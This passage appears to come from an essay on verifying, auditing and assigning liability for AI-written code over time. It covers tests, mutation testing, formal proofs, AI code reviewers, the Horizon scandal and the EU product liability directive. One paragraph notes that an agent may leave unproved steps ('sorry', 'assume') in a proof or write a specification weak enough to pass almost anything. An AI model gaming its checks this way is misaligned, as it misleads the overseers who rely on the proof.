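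Pike (2026), in *Link*, quotes the software executive Jenn Cooper on another limit: "Tests verify that code does what it did before." She adds that whether the earlier behavior was right is a separate question. Cooper also thinks a large set of small tests can make it harder to improve a program's overall structure, which is what agents do worst.

Tests are even weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Fowler's *Recent Changes* (2026) describes a proposal to keep the expected results as data that people can read. For the refund module, that could be a short list: cancel on 1 January and get €364, on 11 April and get €264, on 31 December and get nothing. A claims manager who can't read Python might look at the first line and ask why someone who cancels on the first day still pays for it. If the manager approved the list in 2026, the auditor in 2036 would have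 a named person's approval of the results as well as a passing test.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how much a set of tests would notice. The researchers in the planted-error experiment put small faults into programs for people to find. Here a tool plants the faults, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the altered program, which programmers call a mutant. The score is

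$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants planted}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original code, so no test can catch it. For example, if the module pays only when the number of unused days is greater than zero, changing "greater than" to "at least" makes no difference, because zero days are worth €0 either way. Someone usually has to spot these cases by hand.

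Suppose the only test of the refund module checks that the refund lies between zero and the price. The tool adds `+ 1` to the day count and the refund for 11 April becomes €265, but the test still passes, so the mutant survives. A test that expects exactly €264 would kill it. In *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, Floyd gives an example where all the tests pass but catch only one planted bug in ten. One of the missed bugs turns a discount into a surcharge. Floyd also shows that tests can run every line of a function without detecting any bugs, so the common measure of test coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is weak evidence of their quality.

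A high mutation score means that the tests catch most changes to the module's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If the agent had written `+ 1` and a test expecting €265, the score would be just as high.

The method is most useful before the author leaves, because each surviving mutant marks a choice that nobody has settled. In March 2026 the developer could have taken the surviving `+ 1` to the claims department and asked which version was right. In 2036 the owner can learn from the same result only that the tests wouldn't have caught a change there.

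### Running two versions side by side

Someone replacing old code can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the insurer rewrote the refund module in 2031, it could replay about 200,000 real cancellations through both. A rounding change that moved refunds by one cent would show up in the comparison, even if no specification mentioned rounding.

When nobody wrote a specification, the old version of a program can stand in for one. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that one group used AI to build a working copy of the GNU Cobol compiler in Rust, about 70,000 lines, in three days. He stresses the value of good regression tests, which check that behaviour hasn't changed. In a job like that, running the old program can answer almost every question about what the new one should do.

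A new module that matches the old one repeats its mistakes, so one that matched on all 200,000 cancellations would have kept back a euro each time. When the two versions differ, somebody has to decide which is right, and with no author to ask, the old one looks like the safer choice. Past data also miss some cases. A replay of cancellations up to the end of 2027 would include no yearly policy that began on 1 January 2028, which runs for 366 days. The method also requires the insurer to keep a working copy of the old version and its inputs.

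### A proof about the refund

A formal proof covers every input. Someone states the rule as mathematics, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step from the code to the rule is valid. For example, suppose a policy runs from day *s* to day *e*, and the customer cancels on day *c*. If 1 January is day 1, a policy for the calendar year has *s* = 1 and *e* = 365, and cancelling on 11 April gives *c* = 101. The policy lasts *T* = *e* − *s* + 1 days, and the module refunds *r* = *e* − *c* of them.

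Suppose the rule is that the insurer charges for every day up to and including the cancellation day and refunds all the others. The customer then pays for *c* − *s* + 1 days. To satisfy the rule, the paid days and the refunded days must add up to the whole policy:

$$(c-s+1)+(e-c)=e-s+1=T$$

The *c* disappears, so the result holds for every cancellation date and every length of policy, including leap years. For 11 April it gives 101 + 264 = 365.

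A second requirement might be that the refund never exceeds the price. This needs *e* − *c* ≤ *e* − *s* + 1, which is true only if *c* is at least *s* − 1. A proof checker would reject the claim until somebody dealt with customers who cancel earlier than that. Attempting the proof therefore exposes the €374 refund, which a tester would find only by thinking of an early cancellation.

But the policy terms could equally mean that the cancellation day is unused. The customer would then pay for *c* − *s* days, and the refund would have to be *e* − *c* + 1. The checker would reject the module as written and accept it with `+ 1` added, by the same short argument:

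$$(c-s)+(e-c+1)=e-s+1=T$$

Both proofs are valid. If a court ruled in 2037 that customers should have had the extra day, the proof for €264 would still be valid, but all 400,000 refunds would be a euro short. A vaguer rule would not help, because the module could satisfy it with or without the `+ 1`.

Of all these methods, proof loses least when the author is gone, because nobody has to trust the author. The auditor needs the code, the rule the code must follow, the proof and a working checker. There is good evidence that proof works in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that random test programs exposed faults in every compiler tested. In CompCert, a compiler with a proof for most of its parts, the faults were all in the unproved parts.

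Proofs depend on assumptions about everything around the code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes 16 bugs in three systems with proofs. The bugs came from the specifications, the checking tools and wrong assumptions about unproved software, and none came from the proved protocols. The refund module could fail in the same way. If another program stored the end of the policy as 1 January, the first day without cover, the module would refund €265 and its proof would still hold.

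### Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code

Proving code correct used to take too much work for ordinary business software, but AI is changing that. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, whose checker fills in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof. On an older Dafny test, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have become much better at mathematical proof since then, so success rates in late 2026 are probably far higher.

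In all these tasks, the models started from a specification, which the insurer lacks. As proofs become easier to produce, the remaining work is writing down the right rule, and someone in the claims department can do more of that than a programmer.

An auditor with a checked proof doesn't need to know who or what wrote it, so a model's proof is just as good after the model is retired. The auditor should still check for two weaknesses. The proof may contain `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny, which tell the checker to accept a step without proof, but a quick search will find these. An agent may also have written a specification so weak that almost any program would satisfy it. Finding this requires reading the specification carefully, but it is usually much shorter than the code.

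### Shipping code that nobody has read

For much of 2026, programmers argued about whether anyone needs to read AI-written code when tests and proofs are such durable evidence. The debate was largely due to Robert C. Martin ("Uncle Bob"), whose book *Clean Code* taught many of them to care about readable programs. On 14 April, as Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It.* recounts, Martin argued that people should stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and measure it instead, using methods including test coverage, the size and complexity of modules, the dependencies between them, and mutation testing. The blogger first responded that you still have to read the code, then admitted to not reading every line either.

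On 23 July Martin went further and said his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents". He put the agents under what he called extreme constraints, including several kinds of tests, quality measures and mutation testing, and had very high confidence in code that passed them. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing this to using a compiler, whose machine code he doesn't review either.

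*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes reactions as split between people who insisted on reading every line and people who called reading code a bad habit. Kindel, who has programmed since 1981, thought Martin was right. Martin's own reports soon made the practice sound harder. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes his post of 19 August, which described "a lot of hard, focussed work" that drew on all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code". By then he would run the program, then have one agent diagnose problems, another fix them and another audit the fixes.

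Seemann (2026) mentions in passing, in *Releasing AI-generated software*, that by October Martin had retreated from his set of constraints, which programmers call a harness. Seemann also warns that what anyone wrote about these tools months ago may no longer apply. Martin's retreat doesn't settle whether code needs a human reader.

Seemann first reacted to Martin by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then decided that this was a reflex. Reading never caught every fault, and he sees engineering as making predictions about software that quick feedback can show to be false. Other checks can supply that feedback. They miss faults too, most often because nobody thought to write the relevant test, but the fair standard is whether the process does better than people did. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to AI meeting that standard, though he doesn't claim it has done so everywhere.

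Seemann worries more about the faults that remain. Someone approved the release, and a court will look to that person, because it can't send a language model to prison. He expects people to take the risk anyway, and compares them with drivers in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's driver assistance system in June 2026 on condition that the driver stays responsible.

Martin's compiler comparison is the weakest part of the case for leaving code unread. A programming language's definition gives a compiler's input an exact meaning, so people can tell when the output is wrong, and they have proved much of the CompCert compiler correct. An instruction like "Refund the unused days" has no exact meaning. Thousands of companies also use the same compiler and report its faults, but only one insurer runs the refund module.

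His approach does have some merit for auditors, though. A developer who reads the code carefully and approves it leaves only a name as evidence, whereas an auditor can still run a developer's tests ten years later. They help only if someone can work out what several thousand machine-written tests were for.

Most companies may no longer have a choice about whether to ship AI-generated code. The headline of Cawley's TechRadar article, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026), also states that verification "has not kept pace".

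### AI systems that audit other AI's code

If people don't read the code, another model can. This is cheap enough that the insurer could have a dozen models review the refund module every night. The extra reviews help less if the models miss the same problems.

If the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it each miss 10% of a certain kind of fault, and they fail independently, only 1% of those faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% get past both and the review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family are close to the second case, because they share an architecture, training data and reward signal.

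Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance if three wrong answers were equally tempting. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a second one is less likely to notice those that remain.

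People also share blind spots. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately from the same specification at two universities and ran each on a million tests. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get the same ones wrong.

Model reviewers can also break working code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reported errors in correct code, and that prompts asking them to explain their verdict or propose a fix could make this worse. For that reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which has one company's model check another's work, counts the reviewer's repairs and its new errors separately. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, and a reviewer repairs 10 of the bad ones but breaks 6 of the good ones, the number of correct programs rises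 only to 84, and that total doesn't show the 6 it broke.

False alarms do more harm once the author has gone. In March 2026 the developer could have dismissed one in a minute, but in 2036 the owner may be afraid to ignore it and may change code that was working.

The insurer can protect itself by asking an AI auditor for evidence it can check without trusting the auditor. A claim that early cancellations produce excessive refunds is an opinion, but the insurer can test "cancel on 22 December and the module pays €374" in seconds. A proof that passes a checker is even stronger evidence. It doesn't matter for findings like these whether the auditor resembles the model that wrote the code, though it does matter for faults that neither reports.

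A rule for how to treat the cancellation day would probably help more than changing models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without an outside specification, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. Given the rule "the day of cancellation is unused", almost any current model would find the fault at once.

### Who gets to examine the code

All these methods assume that the examiner can get at the system.

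| Method | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Reading | Source code of the version in use at the time |
| Tests | A copy that runs, and expected results |
| Mutation testing | Source code, tests and permission to run altered copies |
| Comparing versions | Two copies that run, and past inputs |
| Proof | Source code, a written rule and a proof checker |

The insurer's auditor can ask for all of this, but a customer has only a letter with a figure in it. The British Post Office case is the best-known example of what can happen when people have to answer for a system they can't examine, though people wrote that software, long before coding agents existed.

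Post Office branches in Britain are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It could bring these cases without the police or the public prosecutor. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year had been convicted before Horizon. The Law Gazette puts the number convicted between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, which is over 50 a year.

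Some of the money that Horizon reported missing had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't move on, and each further press of the key recorded the delivery again. This made four deliveries in total, so Horizon's accounts showed £24,000 more than was there. Subpostmasters could see a shortfall like that and recount the cash, but they could not look inside the system for the cause.

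Fujitsu knew about many faults in Horizon. Its support staff recorded problems, their symptoms and ways around them in a Known Error Log. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. Shortly before it began, the Post Office's lawyers received a note about a newly discovered fault that made discrepancies disappear from branch accounts, but the defence never got it. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

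The log became central only when 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which at first resisted handing it over. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal found 39 convictions unsafe, as The Justice Gap reported, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more.

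### The presumption that the computer was right

A change in English law made it easier to convict the subpostmasters. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected their accuracy. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office replied that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

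Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, a rule that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right". If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. But the other side usually holds the records that could raise that doubt. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024), a law journal article, points out that the defence may not even know such evidence exists.

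The traditional wording of the presumption, quoted by Green (2023) in *computer says guilty*, refers to "mechanical instruments". The presumption makes some sense for a clock or a set of scales, which usually work and whose failures people notice. Software can run smoothly and still give a wrong answer every time someone presses a particular sequence of keys. Stephen Mason, a retired barrister who specialises in digital evidence, told the ministry in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that applying the presumption indiscriminately to software is a mistake.

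Computers now produce evidence in a large share of criminal cases, so restoring section 69 would stall many trials if every text message needed a certificate. The ministry has suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out what a device merely records, such as photographs and emails. A certificate might not have saved the subpostmasters, since Fujitsu employees vouched for Horizon in court. Fraser has said there is no simple replacement and that the courts will need some flexibility.

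Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views between January and April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its page to summarise the replies "in due course". Meanwhile, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, a supporter of the amendment argued that lone defendants can't take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). When ministers objected that computer evidence was too widespread for a change in the law, Baroness Kidron asked how something so widespread could be allowed to stay "above the law" (Parallel Parliament).

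The government preferred to change the procedural rules of the criminal courts. In the debate of 10 March, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the change would leave in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Kidron asked how someone accused because of a software fault could make their case without proper access to the system. The bill became law on 29 April (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*). Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* listed new rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for using such evidence, but the presumption that it is reliable remains.

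It would do little for the insurer in the dispute over €264, because nobody disputes that the module worked exactly as written. It could matter if the insurer's records showed that a customer had cancelled on 12 April and the customer insisted it was the 11th. But that would be a civil case, and the ministry's review covers only criminal ones. Arbuthnot asked the government to look at the civil rules as well.

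### Audit rights

People wrote Horizon, many of them were still at Fujitsu during the prosecutions, and the company had a written log of known faults. The trouble was that the people who needed this knowledge had no right to it or didn't know it existed, and those who had it kept it from them. The case shows that good records and available experts don't protect people who can't reach them, but it isn't evidence that AI-written code is more dangerous than other code.

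With AI-written code, a customer may have no access to the code, and the company may also have no explanation to give, even if a court orders it to. Disclosure then has to cover things that exist without an author: the version of the code in use on the day in question, the list of known faults, the history of changes including any made remotely, the tests, and a copy on which an independent expert can try inputs. The owner has to keep these from the start, because it can't disclose records that were never made. A company that buys its software can write rights to the same disclosure into the contract, and some courts in the EU will be able to order disclosure in compensation claims.

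Checking code doesn't always require access to it. A refund is simple enough for customers to check if the letter shows the working: "Your cover ended on 11 April. We are refunding 264 unused days at €1 each." Subpostmasters never got an explanation of their shortfalls that they could test in this way. Most of the insurer's customers wouldn't check, but over ten years 400,000 of them would be able to, and only one would need to ask how 11 April was counted.

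## Who pays when old AI-written code causes harm

Someone who suffers a loss because of faulty code, whether a refund that was a euro short or a house fire, can usually seek compensation through contract, negligence or product liability. These claims require proof of different things, so the missing record of how an AI wrote the code matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

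In a contract claim, the claimant has to show that the other side broke a promise. The insurer promised to refund unused days, so a customer who counts 265 of them can sue for the missing euro without proving that anyone was careless or even knowing that software was involved. Normally only the parties to a contract can rely on it, and they may have agreed in advance to limit what either can claim.

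A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. They have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the damage. With AI-written code, the dispute would probably be about whether the developer reviewed and tested it properly. The session transcript might contain a warning from the agent that the developer ignored. Once the transcript is gone, the claimant may be unable to prove that.

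Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not what the developer knew or did. American courts developed this rule in the 1960s, and the EU adopted a version in 1985. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether it applies to software on its own.

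### Why software makers rarely paid

Most software comes with a licence that limits or excludes the maker's liability. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a fault in the program made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the fault and had given other customers a corrected version. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State nevertheless enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the program.

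A licence can't bind a stranger who never accepted it, but a stranger who sues in negligence generally can't recover purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), the standard illustration, workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on four further batches, because that loss did not come from damage to its property.

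Judges made the rule because one mistake can cost a huge number of people money. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Faulty software usually costs people money rather than injuring them, so the rule has protected software makers from a large share of possible claims. The rule has exceptions, including some for careless advice. German tort law has a similar restriction, while French law has no general one.

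Software makers also argued that nobody can write a flawless program. A program with 40 yes-or-no settings has about a trillion combinations, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 35 years.

### The argument over software liability

Supporters of liability reply that the maker is usually in the best position to prevent the harm. Suppose a test costs €50,000 and removes a 1% chance of fires that would cost €10 million. The expected saving is €100,000, so the test is worth doing. But a maker that never has to pay for the fires saves €50,000 by skipping it. Buyers can't easily punish such a maker because they can't see the quality of the code, and the neighbours whose houses burn aren't its customers.

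Opponents of holding makers liable worry that damages could be out of proportion to a program's price. A €20 program might run in a hospital its maker never heard of, and a single claim could ruin a small company. Larger companies can insure themselves, so liability might reduce competition. Makers might also hesitate to release improvements, for fear that a fix would look like an admission of fault.

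The weakest objection is that nobody can write flawless software. Car makers can't build a flawless car either, and the law still expects them to pay for defects. AI is also weakening this objection, since models can now write machine-checked proofs for many small programs. The objection about unforeseeable uses is more serious, and any fair rule has to limit liability to uses the maker could have expected.

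### What the new EU directive covers

EU lawmakers have now sided with liability for injury and for damage to private property or data. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither set of rules, because the old rules apply only to products sold before it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

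Article 4 explicitly makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". A textbook that prints a faulty routine is therefore not a product in this sense, but a heating controller that runs the routine is.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. A company that ships an agent's code is therefore liable on the same terms as one whose staff wrote the code. The definition also covers those who develop a product for their own use. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tells small Austrian businesses that using software internally doesn't make them manufacturers. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but doubtful for a company that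 has an agent write software for internal use, because the company's first commercial use of that software counts as "putting into service", which has the same effect as a sale.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still liable for defects in that software. If a volunteer's faulty patch to the Linux kernel ended up in a heating controller, the controller's maker, not the volunteer who signed off on the patch, would pay the injured person. Supplying software counts as commercial if it is done for a price, or in return for personal data used for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A free download from a company's website can also count, because the definition of commercial supply includes free products.

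A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Because the test is safety, a controller that merely keeps a room two degrees too cold isn't defective. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted private data. They can't claim under the directive for purely financial loss, the defective product itself, or property they use only for work.

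### A house fire in 2035

Suppose a company sells a controller for electric heaters, and an AI agent wrote its firmware, the software built into the device. The firmware counts milliseconds, and the counter resets to zero after about 49.7 days. When the heater comes on, the firmware calculates the counter value at which to switch it off, then checks once a second whether the counter has passed that value. Very occasionally, the switch-off time falls between the last check before the reset and the reset itself. The next check finds a counter near zero, far below the switch-off value, and the heater stays on for another seven weeks.

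The company supplies one of these controllers to a shop on 1 March 2027, and on 15 January 2035 the controller sets fire to a house. The owner can claim for the house, the furniture, and the cost of restoring family photos from a ruined hard drive. They can't claim for the controller or for a laptop they used only at work. If a home insurer has already paid for the damage, it can take over the owner's claim.

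The owner would normally have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. But the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, and those ten years include the time the controller spent in the shop. Here the right expires on 1 March 2037, so the owner has a little over two years from the fire.

The company can escape liability if it proves one of several defences, two of which matter most for old code. The first is that the defect probably did not exist when the company put the product on the market. This defence fails here because the counter fault was there from the start. It would also fail if the 2027 firmware had been correct and an agent had introduced the fault in a 2031 update, because Article 11 excludes the defence when the defect comes from software, including updates, within the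 manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

The same exception applies when a product lacks updates it needs to stay safe. The directive doesn't require companies to supply updates (the EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with that), but a company that could have repaired a dangerous controller and didn't can't argue that the danger arose later. If the company sent out a repair and the owner carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce the compensation.

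The other defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't help the company that none of its staff understood the firmware. Programmers have known about counter resets for decades, so the defence would fail for that fault. For a subtler fault, the defence depends on which period counts. Article 11 refers both to the time of sale and to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. On the stricter reading, a fault that nobody could have found in 2027 stops being excusable once a 2032 model could find it and the company could still send an update. Companies that never run AI auditors would then gradually lose the defence as those auditors improve.

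### How the owner proves the defect

The owner has a burnt controller and no access to the firmware. If the owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

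Article 10 then reduces what the owner has to prove. In the situations below, the court presumes a missing element unless the company disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes | In the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It refuses to hand over the firmware |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The controller has no overheating cut-off, although the law requires one |
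| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use did the damage | Defect | The controller bursts into flames on the wall |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The firmware can leave a heater on, and the heater started the fire |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The fire destroyed the memory chip, and experts can't reconstruct what happened |

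In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council add that a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This could matter a great deal for software, since every copy of a version is the same. Once one owner proved the counter fault, owners of other controllers with that version would have much less to prove.

### The same fault in 2039

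Another house burns down in 2039 because of the same fault, in a controller that also reached the market on 1 March 2027. The owner's right to compensation under the directive expired in 2037, two years before the fire. Under EU product rules, the time limit normally runs from the date each item reached the market. If a neighbour's identical controller reached the market in 2030 and also caught fire in 2039, the neighbour could claim until 2040.

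The extension to 25 years wouldn't help the first owner. It applies only to people who couldn't sue within ten years because a personal injury was slow to appear. Someone who breathed smoke in the 2035 fire and developed lung disease in 2041 would have the usual three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the disease, the defect and who was liable. They could not sue after 1 March 2052. Burns and damage to the house from the 2039 fire would not qualify for the extension.

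A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary repair does not. Suppose that in 2031 the company sent out an update that let the controller run industrial heaters, a use that the original risk assessment had not considered and that increased the risk of fire. The update would probably be a substantial modification, and the owner could then sue until 2041.

Otherwise, the owner would have to rely on national law. German courts have long let people sue manufacturers for negligence separately from product liability, and since a 1968 case about a faulty chicken vaccine, a manufacturer whose defective product did the damage has had to prove that it was not at fault. The directive preserves national rules that rest on grounds other than the defectiveness of the product. In June, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026)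 described it as unsettled whether the German rule qualifies. The answer could determine whether owners of old devices get any compensation.

The ten-year limit makes sense for products that wear out, but code doesn't, and many organisations depend on programs several times that age, as the American government's list of old systems showed. Without a limit, though, a company would have to insure itself indefinitely against faults in products it no longer sells.

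Some victims will have nobody left to compensate them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or authorised representative, or in some cases the company that stored and dispatched the product. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify one of these businesses, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. None of this helps if the manufacturer was an EU company that has since gone bankrupt. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they don't have to.

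### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and many will probably miss the date. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by August:

- Hungary adopted its law in December 2025.
- Lithuania adopted its law in June 2026.
- Croatia followed in July 2026.

Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Since then, according to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, a ministry draft was open for comment until 12 November, but parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December.

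A country's delay in writing the directive into national law can hurt claimants, because a directive places duties on governments and normally can't be enforced directly against a company. Someone injured by a controller that reached the market in such a country in January 2027 might have to rely on the old national law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

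The national versions also differ, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Countries may depart from the state-of-knowledge defence, and Finland will continue to do without it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, so claimants there may obtain a presumption more easily. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this change.

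### What a maker without records risks

The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal. A company can't disclose a session transcript that the coding tool deleted after 30 days, so the loss shouldn't by itself lead a court to presume a defect. A company might therefore conclude that it is safer to keep no records.

That would be a mistake under strict liability, because the company has to prove its defences and rebut any presumption against it. To show that a defect arose after the sale, it needs to know which version it shipped in 2027. To show that a fire had another cause, it may need the test results and the history of known faults. If nobody can explain the code, the owner is also more likely to persuade a court that proof is excessively difficult. Losing the instruction that led the agent to write the faulty check matters much less, because the reason for a defect does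 not excuse it.

Records can also hurt the company. A transcript in which the agent warned about counter resets would be damaging in a negligence case and would help an owner prove the defect under the directive. Reed Smith says that in many EU countries even communications with in-house lawyers are not legally protected from disclosure. It advises companies to review what they keep and work out how quickly staff could find and explain it.

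In American federal courts, parties must preserve relevant electronic records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If they fail to and the records can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. Only a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence risks the heaviest sanctions, such as an instruction to the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable. Routine deletion in April 2026 is unlikely to cause trouble in a case about a fire in 2035, but deleting the same files the week after the fire might lose the case.

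### The missing euro

The insurer's customers can't claim compensation under the new directive. The refund module went into service in March 2026, nine months before the directive starts to apply, and their loss is purely financial, which the directive doesn't cover. The module also isn't defective in the directive's sense, because it endangered nobody.

The customers' best claim is in contract, and it may be a strong one. Under a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms, when a standard term in a consumer contract is unclear, the interpretation most favourable to the consumer prevails. The insurer's terms never defined "unused days", so a court could well decide that the day of cancellation was unused and that customers should have received €265. The missing explanation of why the agent wrote `(end_date - cancel_date).days` would then make little difference. Even a 2026 email showing that the legal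 department chose to count that day as cover would not help the insurer unless the customers had been able to see that choice.

Time limits on claims could reduce the total payout. In Germany, for example, most contract claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the customer knew or should have known the facts behind the claim, and usually after ten years regardless. Some of the 400,000 customers would be too late by 2036. Hardly anyone will sue individually over one euro, so the rest would depend on a consumer organisation suing for all of them, a regulator acting, or the insurer choosing to pay.

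A small Canadian case suggests how courts may treat a company that blames its software. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees. His loss was purely financial, but relying on false information is a recognised exception to the rule against compensating such losses. The ruling isn't binding on other courts, and it concerned software that gave information directly to a customer, not code that calculates refunds in the background.

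### Whether the AI provider has to pay

The insurer might try to recover the cost from the company whose model wrote the module, but the contract could limit how much it recovers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 commercial terms limited each company's liability to roughly the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the insurer had paid €20,000 for its coding agents that year, it could recover at most €20,000 of the €400,000. If it had changed provider in 2028, the limit might be close to nothing, depending on which twelve months counted. Providers often revise their terms, so the insurer should keep a copy of the terms that applied in March 2026.

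Both companies also promised to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright. This indemnity would help if a programmer sued over copied code, but it doesn't cover original code that is wrong. The insurer would also have to show that the agent had made a mistake, which would be very hard if the instruction never mentioned the cancellation day.

The owner of the burnt house never agreed to those terms, and under the directive no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The directive also treats AI providers as manufacturers of their AI systems, so if the controller contained a model that decided when to heat the house, the model's provider could be liable for a defective component alongside the controller's maker.

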